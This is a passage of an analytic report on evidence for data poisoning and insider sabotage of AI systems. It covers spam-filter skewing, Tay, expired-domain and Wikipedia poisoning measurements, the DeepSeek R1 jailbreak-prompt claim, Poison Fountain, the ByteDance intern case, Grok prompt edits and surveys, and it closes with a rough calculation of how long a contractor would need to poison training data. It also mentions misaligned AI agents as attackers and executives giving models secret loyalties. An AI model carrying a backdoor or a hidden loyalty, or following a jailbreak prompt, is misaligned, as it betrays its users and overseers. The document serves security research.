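| Spammers report their own mail to Gmail as legitimate, 2017–18 | Yes | Not disclosed | No |
| Twitter users get Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, 2016 | Yes, in conversation | Its posts changed, perhaps without any training | No |
| DeepSeek R1 responds to a prompt about a well-known jailbreaker, 2025 | Plausible, not shown | Not shown | Claimed |
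| Poison Fountain serves faulty code to web crawlers, 2026 | Into a public web archive | Not shown | No |

### Spam reports and a chatbot on Twitter

Gmail users can correct the spam filter by reporting a message as "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spam groups exploited this by reporting huge numbers of their own messages as not spam. Bursztein worked at Google, which saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

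Each false report is a dirty-label poison example. In a word-count filter, it would lower the weights of the words spammers like to use, so more of their mail gets through. Bursztein calls this model skewing. The attack has no trigger because it affects ordinary spam words wherever they appear. The attempts are well documented, since the account comes from the company under attack, but Bursztein gives no figures for how much extra spam reached inboxes.

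Bursztein recommends that developers limit how many training examples any one user or small group contributes, compare each new filter with the old one on the same traffic, and keep a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal messages that every new filter must classify correctly before launch. The limit would also hinder someone planting a backdoor from a few accounts, but the other two defences would probably miss a rare trigger.

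It is less clear whether anyone poisoned the training data of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users quickly got it to post offensive messages. Microsoft's Peter Lee apologised but, according to PCWorld, did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that when users asked Tay to "repeat after me", it learned the phrase as well as repeating it. If it only repeated the phrase, nobody poisoned any training data. In either case, the offensive messages appeared in public, whereas a backdoor is meant to stay hidden until it is triggered.

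### How much of a dataset an outsider could change

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured how much of some real datasets an outsider could alter, but they did not alter any of the datasets themselves.

They first looked at ten image datasets. Each is a list of web addresses, usually with captions, and users have to download the images from those addresses. Some of the domains have expired, so an attacker could buy them and replace the images for everyone who downloads the dataset later. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any one of the ten datasets, which is roughly 40,000 of the about 408 million images listed in LAION-400M.

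To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests, which they answered with an error page instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers also trained a model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. In 60% of cases, the model gave a particular image the wrong label they had chosen. This attack targets chosen images and has no trigger, but it shows that an outsider could afford to poison enough images to affect a model.

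Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already poisoned a dataset this way by looking for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In one dataset, they checked every domain with more than ten images and found one match, owned by a domain speculator who was serving adverts. LAION-400M was harder to check because about 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. The researchers sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious. An attacker who had changed a few images on an obscure domain could easily have escaped this search.

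Text datasets can be poisoned in a different way, by editing a Wikipedia article shortly before it is copied. Developers train on copies of Wikipedia that its operators make twice a month, and an edit in the copy stays there even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. Articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when a particular one will be copied. Carlini and colleagues could mostly estimate this to within about 30 minutes. From records of past edits, they calculated that about 32% of removals took more than an hour.

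Combining these, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The figure is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit gets into the copy, because anyone who tried to vandalise the whole encyclopedia would be banned. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would have to vandalise nearly 4,000, although repeated attempts on the same articles would improve the odds. For Wikipedias in 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

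Graf and colleagues extended this kind of measurement to comments on ordinary web pages. They multiplied the share of crawled pages with a comment section by the share of comments that survive text extraction and the share of those pages that pass the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, and poisoning 250 pages would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has nowhere to comment. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments if every site accepted them, but many sites require a login or have moderators.

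Several dataset maintainers responded to Carlini and colleagues' warnings. Six of the ten image datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes with any change to the file. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged its vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues suggested that it copy articles in random order, or hold each copy back for a day so that volunteers could remove bad edits. About 90% of such removals happen within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes.

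Checking the hashes means losing much of the dataset, though. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing, and a strict check would discard them all. Three newer datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. The defence also assumes that the people who maintain the dataset are honest. If one of them poisons an image before calculating its hash, the poisoned version will pass the check.

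### The DeepSeek R1 claim

In January 2025, people found that a short prompt could get DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, to drop its safety restrictions. The prompt mentioned "Pliny the Liberator", a pseudonymous researcher known for publishing jailbreaks, and asked the model to look into Pliny's work and free itself in the same way. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) presented this as a real case of data poisoning. It concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's public code repository, which contained jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

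They showed that the prompt worked without an internet connection, so R1 wasn't reading the repository at the time. The claim that the prompt worked because R1 had been trained on the repository is an inference. Public code used to train a model may well include Pliny's repository, but the model could also have learned about Pliny from news articles and social media. The prompt is also an open request to break the model's rules, so it might have worked as an ordinary jailbreak on a model with weak restrictions, whether or not any of Pliny's text was in the training data.

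Some simple tests would have helped. If the prompt works equally well with an invented name in place of Pliny's, the name is not a trigger. If R1 completes distinctive passages from the repository with search turned off, it probably trained on them. Someone could also try the prompt on a model that finished training before the repository existed. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report no such tests and did not examine the training data.

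They also cite a July 2024 prediction by Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, that poison would take about six months to show up in new models. R1 came out six months later, but companies release new models so often that one was bound to fit the prediction.

Banerjee and Aarne later stated as fact that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" and used the case as their evidence that such attacks are already happening. Their only source for the claim is the post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator. DeepSeek may well have trained on the repository, but the evidence that this created a backdoor is weak.

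Several similar stories involve search rather than training. Pliny also claimed to have jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with text placed online months earlier, but by Pliny's own account, quoted by The Stack, the model found the text through its search tool, which makes the attack a prompt injection. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a fake ranking of hot-dog-eating technology reporters and saw leading chatbots repeat it within 24 hours. Companies don't retrain their models that fast, so the chatbots had almost certainly looked it up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group dedicated to poisoning got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which shows an effect on search answers but not on a model's weights.

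### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, an open campaign to damage AI models, launched in January 2026. It gives website owners links to a nearly endless supply of corrupted text and code, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Its organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want to "inflict damage" on it. Futurism reports that they work for major US AI companies, but this claim comes from a source who spoke to The Register, and nobody has publicly identified the organisers. If it is true, some people inside the industry are willing to sabotage its models, though this project needs no insider access.

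The organisers took inspiration from experiments in which Anthropic and others poisoned models with about 250 documents, all of which taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's documents, however, have no trigger and contain many different mistakes, and a model trained on them also sees an enormous amount of correct code. Halder and colleagues found that this sort of general damage depends on the proportion of the training data that is poisoned, so a few hundred documents should do almost nothing to a large model.

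The best evidence of Poison Fountain's reach comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They checked samples of its code by hand and found made-up facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of them. They then ran the code through the filters used on the training data for StarCoder2, an open code model. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. These filters mainly check a file's format and don't test whether the program works.

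Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also traced the output of Poison Fountain and two crawler tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three web addresses people had disclosed on Reddit. Other websites may be serving the same material without announcing it, so the real number could be much higher. Still, a single Common Crawl snapshot contains billions of pages, so 564 documents would be fewer than one in a million.

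One page had made it further, into FineWeb, the filtered dataset that *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* later used. It came from a tarpit called Nepenthes, and Common Crawl captured the page in early 2025, long before Poison Fountain existed.

None of this shows that any model got worse. A company might remove the code with private filters, or train on it without a noticeable loss of accuracy. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that company filtering makes commercial models hard to poison, and that hospitals and banks may be easier targets because they use narrower datasets and fewer checks. It gives no measurements for either claim.

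Poisoning also seems to attract little interest, even among AI's opponents. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 3,312 anti-AI actions, including some that were only discussed, in Reddit posts up to June 2026. Of these, 4.6% involved data poisoning. Disguising images so that models can't learn from them was far more common.

### What a lack of reports can show

If outsiders had planted backdoors in commercial models, they might not have been noticed. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and an attacker with a working one has good reason to keep it secret and use it sparingly. Even when the attacker uses it, the victim might see only insecure code and take it for an ordinary mistake.

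A little probability makes this more precise. Let d be the chance that a backdoor, if it existed, would have become public by now. Then

odds of a backdoor after hearing nothing = odds before × (1 − d)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model has a backdoor, and then hears no reports of one. If a backdoor would have had a 5% chance of being publicly reported, their estimate should fall only to about 9.5%. If that chance was 90%, their estimate should fall to about 1%. Nobody knows the real chance of a report, but for a rare trigger it is probably closer to 5%. It should be higher for the kind of general damage Poison Fountain is meant to cause, because developers test their models' performance constantly, though they might not publish what they find.

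Under this formula, however, seeing no backdoor behavior can never raise the odds that hidden backdoors are common, because a clean model would show none either.

The public cases are also a skewed sample. Pliny and the organisers of Poison Fountain wanted attention, Tay failed in public, and the attacks on Gmail are known because a Google employee wrote about them. An attack would be missing from this sample if the attacker wanted secrecy and the targeted company preferred not to discuss it.

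Searching for attacks is more informative than waiting for reports of them. Carlini and colleagues' search for hijacked domains covered only two datasets and one attack method, but it had a real chance of finding something. They could run it because the datasets were public, whereas outsiders can't search a company's private post-training data.

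## Cases of insiders who interfered with AI systems

Companies seldom let outsiders inspect their private data, so most of what the public knows about insiders comes from dismissals, lawsuits and criminal charges. The case closest to data poisoning happened at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In August 2024 it dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, whom it accused of sabotaging his own team's training runs. Chinese media call this the "poisoning" case, although it is doubtful that anyone poisoned data.

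### An intern on a shared training cluster

Tian was a graduate student at Peking University and had been an intern in ByteDance's commercialisation technology team since 2021. He said he was the team's longest-serving intern. In 2024 he was in charge of extending an image generator called VAR to work from written prompts. He trained it on a computer cluster shared with several other projects.

There are three accounts of what Tian did. ByteDance gave its account in an internal notice of 5 November 2024, described in the Chinese news report *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). Tian gave his on a podcast released on 12 October 2026. According to Sleepy's commentary *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), former colleagues published a long rebuttal less than 13 hours later, and five named people vouched for it. The table draws on a comparison of the three accounts in Zimubang's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026).

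| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About five times in roughly ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Target | The team's research projects | One other intern's jobs | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A program that stopped or froze the jobs | Changes to shared training software and to a model's weights |
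| Motive | Anger over how the team shared its resources | Stopping an intern who took other people's computing time | His own project's need for computing power |

Tian says that a new intern with administrator rights kept shutting down quieter colleagues' programs, and that complaints to the team's leader achieved nothing. He had ChatGPT write a program to shut down the new intern's programs in return. "It was me fighting fire with fire," he told foreign reporters. He denies that he was ever short of computing power.

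His former colleagues describe a contest for GPUs, the chips used to train models. When ByteDance started Goku, a video generator, in April 2024, it received about as many GPUs as VAR. The company began to favour Goku in June, and the colleagues say the sabotage shifted towards it between May and July. That shift fits the motive ByteDance gave, but the alleged start of the sabotage in March fits it less well, because the first target, an image generator called LlamaGen, used no more than 100 GPUs. The colleagues wrote that LlamaGen was not yet part of any large-scale competition for computing power, as 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports.

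### What the colleagues say he altered

The colleagues allege that Tian added random noise to the weights of a pretrained text model that LlamaGen relied on. LlamaGen trained badly until its developers downloaded a fresh copy of those weights, but they did not find the cause at the time. The colleagues also allege that Tian later changed PyTorch, the software library the team used for training, so that runs failed in ways that looked like hardware faults or bad luck.

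One of the alleged changes affected the order of the training data. When many machines train one model, they need to shuffle the data identically so that each can take a different share. The colleagues published code that would have made each machine shuffle differently. The model would then have trained on some examples more than once and missed others, and nobody could have repeated the run exactly. Because the examples themselves would have stayed the same, this is sabotage of training rather than data poisoning as defined here.

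The colleagues also accuse Tian of leaving a "backdoor", by which they mean a hidden way to run commands on the team's computers. They do not allege that any model learned to react to a trigger. The affected models, LlamaGen and Goku, generate images and video respectively and are not language models, although Insurance Journal (2024) described the case as an attack on ByteDance's "large language model training infrastructure".

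If the colleagues are right, the damage was considerable. Goku's training broke down every day or two at first, and later rarely ran for more than two or three hours. In the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock.

ByteDance confirmed the dismissal in October 2024 but said that the incident had not harmed any commercial project or online service, Fortune (2024) reported. It also rejected a rumour that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Wu, a reporter at the news site TechNode. The company had an interest in playing the incident down, and the colleagues, who lost months of work, had reason to stress the harm. ByteDance later sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, far less than the rumoured loss. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the amount roughly matched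 the direct losses, including wasted computing power.

### Two days in July

By the colleagues' account, the discovery was partly luck. On the morning of 30 July 2024, someone investigating another failure noticed odd changes in the data-loading code on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. Tian told the team's leader that he had just wanted to learn from the code, and the team, lacking further evidence, did not pursue the matter further that day. On 31 July another colleague found scripts in Tian's personal folder that looked designed to disrupt training. The team spent the day matching them to the failures of the previous months, and ByteDance's security staff then questioned him.

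The colleagues say that until then, Tian had been in the group chat where they discussed the failures and had attended the meetings about them. They allege that he used what he learned to adjust the sabotage. An outsider would not have known which explanations the team had already ruled out.

They also make an accusation about a demonstration version of VAR that colleagues tested every day. They say the team discovered after Tian left that it was running PixArt, an openly available image generator, and that a hidden step added "City" to every prompt. Testers had wondered why buildings kept appearing in the background. The engineer who installed the demonstration had received it as a sealed program and couldn't see inside it. If this is true, the team used the wrong model for months and noticed a symptom without finding the cause.

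No court is known to have accepted these accusations. The people who vouch for them include two joint first authors of the Goku paper and the first author of the LlamaGen paper, so they were well placed to know, but they also consider themselves the victims. The code they published is evidence that someone wrote the scripts, but weaker evidence of who ran each one, when they ran it, and which of the many failures it caused.

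### Denials and a judgment

ByteDance says it sued because Tian denied everything. According to company insiders, he blamed a different intern and complained to the police that people were spreading lies about him. Tian now says that he never blamed anyone else, that he went to the police to find out who was posting about him online, and that he apologised at a large internal meeting at the end of July 2024. He has admitted interfering with at least one colleague's training jobs, but how much more he did is still disputed.

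The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case on 25 November 2024. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024) reports that ByteDance asked for a public apology and 20,000 yuan in expenses besides the 8 million yuan. Nine days after the court accepted the case, the VAR paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The court has since ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but it rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that Tian also forfeited all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so it is unclear whether he owes the wages on top of that sum. ByteDance's appeal was still undecided in mid-October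 2026.

Since nobody had published the ruling by then, the reasons for the low award are unknown. The court may have doubted the extent of the sabotage, or accepted it but found the losses poorly documented. Its finding of breach of contract is also much narrower than the colleagues' account of five months of disguised attacks.

### Unauthorised instructions for Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI reported two incidents in 2025 involving the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Editing it changes the model's behaviour immediately, without changing its weights.

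In February, users who asked Grok to reveal its instructions found that one was to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had added that instruction without approval, thinking it would help. The company removed it after users complained.

In the second incident, on 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on X about unrelated subjects. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had changed the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed the usual review of such changes. It did not name the person or explain the motive.

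Thousands of people saw Grok misbehave, but only xAI's own statements support the claim that individual employees acted without permission. Because the failure was public, xAI found the cause quickly and announced the results of its investigation the next day.

### Trade secrets and a hidden recorder

Insiders have also stolen information from AI companies without altering any of their systems. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described the chips, networking equipment and software in the data centres where Google trains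 its large models.

While still at Google, Ding founded an AI company in China, acted as its chief executive and told potential investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology to build a supercomputer. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. The jury therefore heard evidence that he wanted to build a business and that he intended to benefit the Chinese state.

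Google did not notice the uploads for well over a year. According to the 2024 indictment, it detected a later upload in December 2023, and Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work. Google searched his earlier activity after learning that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of another company. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning his badge at a US office, making it look as if he was working there while he was in China.

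The OpenAI case is still only an accusation. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 of installing it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Security cameras had filmed the engineer near the room on several dates, although the engineer was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. OpenAI believes the recorder had been there for about two days.

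FBI Director Kash Patel said the aim was to capture discussions of the company's most advanced technology. The engineer is charged with intercepting conversations, not with espionage. Ifeng reported in November 2026 that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported in October 2026 that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

### Remote workers under false names

A company can also hire an insider without knowing who the person is. North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs abroad under stolen or invented identities, and they send most of their pay home. They usually need a helper in the country where they claim to live, who receives the company's laptop and keeps it connected so that they appear to be there.

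Christina Chapman of Arizona kept dozens of laptops at home for a scheme that placed North Korean workers at 309 US companies. The scheme ran for about three years and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman pleaded guilty and was sentenced in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. In a separate case in Missouri, prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans in December 2024 and alleged that some had threatened to publish employers' confidential information unless the employers paid them.

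Two incidents came closer to AI development. In June 2025, federal prosecutors in Massachusetts alleged that a member of another such scheme had opened technical files, including some under US export controls, at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The allegation concerns theft, and prosecutors did not say that anyone had changed a model or its data.

The other incident involved KnowBe4, a security-training company in Florida. In July 2024, the company reported that it had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews and a background check. The engineer was a North Korean using a stolen American identity and an altered stock photo. The laptop KnowBe4 sent began loading malware as soon as it arrived. The company's security staff noticed and cut it off within about half an hour, before the engineer gained access to any company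 data.

Many North Korean workers hired under false identities simply did the job, and they lasted longer than those who did not. No publicly known prosecution involves such a worker writing, rating or labelling training data. That work is often remote and often subcontracted, so it seems to suit the same scheme. But most of these workers apparently want a salary, which they could lose by damaging the employer's product.

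### Whether anyone touched the training data

| Case | What the insider altered or took | Was training data touched? | How well established |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Tian's account | Stopped or froze an intern's training jobs | No | Tian admits it |
| ByteDance, colleagues' account | Shared training software and a text model's weights | Its order, but not its content | Alleged |
| Grok, February and May 2025 | The chatbot's standing instructions | No | xAI's own account |
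| Linwei Ding | Documents on chips and data centres | No | Jury verdict |
| OpenAI engineer | Conversations in a meeting room | No | Charged, pleaded not guilty |
| Worker at a defence contractor | Technical files | Not alleged | Prosecutors' allegation |
| KnowBe4's new employee | Nothing, since staff stopped the malware | No | The company's own account |

There is no public case of an insider planting a trigger backdoor in a language model. The ByteDance case involved no poison examples and no trigger, even by the colleagues' account.

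The cases show that some insiders have enough motive to act. Tian had a grievance, Ding wanted to get rich, and the North Korean workers earned money for a government. Poison Fountain's organisers, if they do work for AI companies, object to the technology. These motives don't all suit a backdoor equally well. An insider angry about GPUs wants a rival's training run to fail soon, and can crash it. A backdoor is useful only after the company releases the model, and only to someone who can get the trigger into the model's input, so it would suit a foreign intelligence service better than an intern with a grievance.

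Access seems to have been easy in both cases. Tian worked on the cluster every day, so he did not need to break in. If he did alter the code that feeds data to the models, he could have changed the data as well. The person who rewrote Grok's instructions in May 2025 got past a review process meant for such changes. Neither case shows that either person could have made a backdoor work, which takes some skill and, as the experiments with preference data suggest, some luck with the trigger.

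Detection was fastest where the effects were visible. Grok's users noticed within hours, and KnowBe4's software raised an alarm within minutes. Ding's copying, which disrupted nothing, went unnoticed for more than a year. At ByteDance, the colleagues say, training kept failing for months before the team of engineers suspected a person. A backdoor would not have made the training fail, so the engineers would have had no reason to investigate.

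Login records and saved files were more useful once somebody became suspicious. ByteDance's engineers used them to identify one suspect in a day, and Google could use them to reconstruct uploads from the previous year. An investigator who suspected a poisoned dataset would need similar records of who added or changed each example.

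## Surveys and expert assessments of the insider threat

A handful of cases from AI companies can't show what insiders usually do. Better evidence exists about people who sabotage ordinary computer systems, and several research groups have surveyed people who build machine-learning systems. Assessments of who might plant a trigger rely much more on judgment and guesswork.

### Forty-nine acts of sabotage

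The *Insider Threat Study* (2005) examined 49 acts of sabotage by insiders at American organisations between 1996 and 2002. It was a joint project of the US Secret Service and the CERT Coordination Center, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers read court records and investigators' reports, and interviewed people at 25 companies and 39 police or prosecutors' offices. They left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information.

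Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the sabotage cases, and in 92% a particular event, such as a dismissal or a dispute with the employer, prompted the insider to act. Four in five insiders had already worried someone with their behaviour, for example by arguing with colleagues or missing work. In 31% of cases, someone else knew something about what the insider was planning or doing.

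In 61% of the study's cases, the insider used only simple methods, such as typing ordinary commands or taking advantage of poor physical security. The closest thing to a planted trigger was a logic bomb, code that waits for a set date or event before doing damage, which at least one insider built and tested.

People discovered 63% of the incidents through an irregularity in the data or the system, and 42% through a system failure (some involved both). Investigators used system logs to identify 70% of the insiders, although about three-quarters of all the insiders had tried to hide their identities or actions. Sabotage that caused no failure and no obvious irregularity would rarely have entered the sample. A dormant backdoor causes neither, so the study provides little evidence of how often insiders commit such subtle sabotage.

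The researchers found their cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations, and warn that the cases may not be representative. The cases also predate chatbots by two decades. Nobody knows how many employees had similar grievances and did nothing, so the study can't be used to estimate the chance that an angry employee becomes a saboteur.

In 2004, CERT, the Secret Service and the trade magazine *CSO* surveyed 500 security and law-enforcement executives to measure how common insider attacks were. Thirty percent of respondents couldn't tell where attacks had come from. Among those who could, 71% reported known or suspected attacks by outsiders and 29% by insiders.

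### What machine-learning practitioners report

Practitioners worry about poisoning. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning and four chose backdoored models. Each organisation could pick only one attack, but the published answers add up to 29. The question was about damage, not likelihood, and one security analyst said that such attacks looked "futuristic" next to phishing and malware. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

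The interviewers all worked at Microsoft, which sells both machine-learning services and security products. Vendor surveys deserve some caution because alarming answers help vendors sell their products. This survey does report its counts and disclose that most of the organisations came from security-sensitive fields. Of the 25 organisations that answered, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their systems, but this finding is a weak guide to companies in general and does not measure how often they are attacked.

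Surveys that ask what has actually happened are more useful. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and 24 said that somebody had circumvented their AI systems. Many of their descriptions were vague or concerned data breaches and other ordinary security problems. Five described attacks on machine learning itself, and two of those were poisoning.

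One of the two poisoning reports has few details. The other came from a respondent whose company used a partner's employees to label training data. The respondent wrote that those employees, who felt threatened by automation, "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort, harming the models". The remark is anonymous and unchecked, gives no dates or numbers, and describes general damage rather than a trigger backdoor. But it does describe people with legitimate access deliberately spoiling training data, which none of the public cases at AI companies clearly involved.

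Respondents who thought poisoning was irrelevant most often said this was because outsiders couldn't access their data. One wrote, "No one can access the training samples," but someone must have had access to create them. These respondents overlooked their company's own staff and the people it pays to label examples.

A larger survey has the same limitation, since its access figures cover third parties and not insiders. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) asked 271 practitioners about access to their systems. Of these, 71.6% said their training data was closed to third parties, and 6.6% said it was open to them. An attacker who wants to use a backdoor usually also has to send inputs to the finished model, and only 4.7% of respondents allowed third parties both to access training data and to send inputs.

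The 4.7% may understate the problem of backdoors because it leaves out insiders. The researchers counted employees and clients separately from third parties. The figure also leaves out indirect routes. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from elsewhere, which could already contain a backdoor. About a third of respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, so the results may not describe large AI developers well.

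A newer survey adds little. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, questioned 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. Those who had studied cybersecurity tended to be more concerned about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017), while studying machine learning made no clear difference (p = 0.101). But the researchers ran six such comparisons, and the cybersecurity result would not survive a standard correction for that number, which would require a p-value below about 0.008.

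### Banerjee and Aarne's ranking of attackers

Banerjee and Aarne offer a direct assessment of who might tamper with a leading AI model. They consider four kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | How likely to try | Main strength | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Most likely | Money, skilled teams and secret knowledge of software flaws | Diplomatic costs and retaliation |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | Legitimate access and knowledge of gaps in monitoring | Criminal prosecution |
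| Terrorist groups | Moderately likely, but less likely to succeed | Can poison public data without any access | Little money or skill |
| Misaligned AI agents | Possible in the near future | Access to the systems they help to build | Ability |

They leave out criminal gangs because ransomware and theft pay better than poisoning a model. They do mention that an attacker could profit by buying certain investments and then making models overly optimistic about them. But the attacker would have to predict how closely traders follow the models, and regulators might notice the trades.

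The ranking comes from reasoning about motives, abilities and consequences. Banerjee and Aarne don't give a probability or time period for "moderately likely", so nobody could later check whether they were right. Their main real-world example, the DeepSeek R1 claim, did not involve an insider.

The top two categories also overlap, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge, because an intelligence service can recruit an employee. The overlap matters more than they suggest. They argue that most post-training data can be poisoned only from inside. If so, a government trying to poison it would usually need an insider's help or an insider's stolen password. The lower ranking of insiders therefore shouldn't reassure a company, because the same person may belong to both categories.

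They expect the threat of prosecution to deter some insiders. In the sabotage cases, the U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center found that 85% of the saboteurs had not considered how severe the consequences might be. This suggests that the threat of punishment is a poor defence against someone in a rage. It doesn't show that the threat fails to deter insiders generally, because people who considered the consequences and changed their minds would not be in the sample. A recruited agent would presumably think harder about the risk, but might also have a government willing to shelter them.

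Banerjee and Aarne think US espionage law clearly applies to an insider who corrupts a model if a foreign government is involved. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably turn to the main US computer-crime law. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether that law covers employees who corrupt a model using authorized access.

Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about executives. If a company's models suddenly became far more capable, its leaders might be tempted to give them a secret loyalty, meaning a lasting disposition to serve one person's interests across many situations. Unlike a backdoor, a secret loyalty wouldn't need a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models aren't capable enough to scheme for anyone in this way, so their argument about executives mostly concerns the future.

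Banerjee and Aarne cite the blood-testing company Theranos, the energy company Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as precedents for unaccountable leadership. Theranos and Enron mainly show that executives can deceive investors. Volkswagen is more relevant to backdoors than Banerjee and Aarne recognise, because its cars contained software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only then. This behaviour stayed hidden for years even though regulators tested the cars. However, Volkswagen's engineers wrote it as ordinary code, whereas an insider who plants a backdoor through training data depends on the model learning it from examples.

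Other recent warnings are mostly about secrecy. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that, after prosecutors brought the case over the hidden recorder, researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can see. A company that failed to keep a recorder out of its conference room may also struggle to protect its training data, but this is a guess based on its general carefulness rather than on evidence about the data.

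### How long a contractor would need

The partner's employees in Grosse and colleagues' survey did much the same work as the contractors whom Souly and colleagues think an attacker could infiltrate. A rough calculation shows what such an attack would depend on:

working days = N ÷ (p × u × d)

Here N is the number of poison examples that must reach training, p is the share that pass review, u is the share of accepted examples that the developer actually uses, and d is the number of examples the contractor writes in a day. Suppose the attack takes 100 poison examples, half pass review, the developer uses one accepted example in five, and the contractor writes 20 a day. Then

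100 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 × 20) = 50 working days

So the contractor would have to write 1,000 poison examples over about ten weeks. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Poison examples written | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 |
| 50 poison examples are enough | 500 | 25 |
| 250 are needed | 2,500 | 125 |
| 90% pass review | 556 | 28 |
| 10% pass review | 5,000 | 250 |
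| The developer uses every accepted example | 200 | 10 |
| The developer uses one in 50 | 10,000 | 500 |
| The contractor writes 5 a day | 1,000 | 200 |
| Nine-tenths of the contractor's work is honest | 1,000 | 500 |

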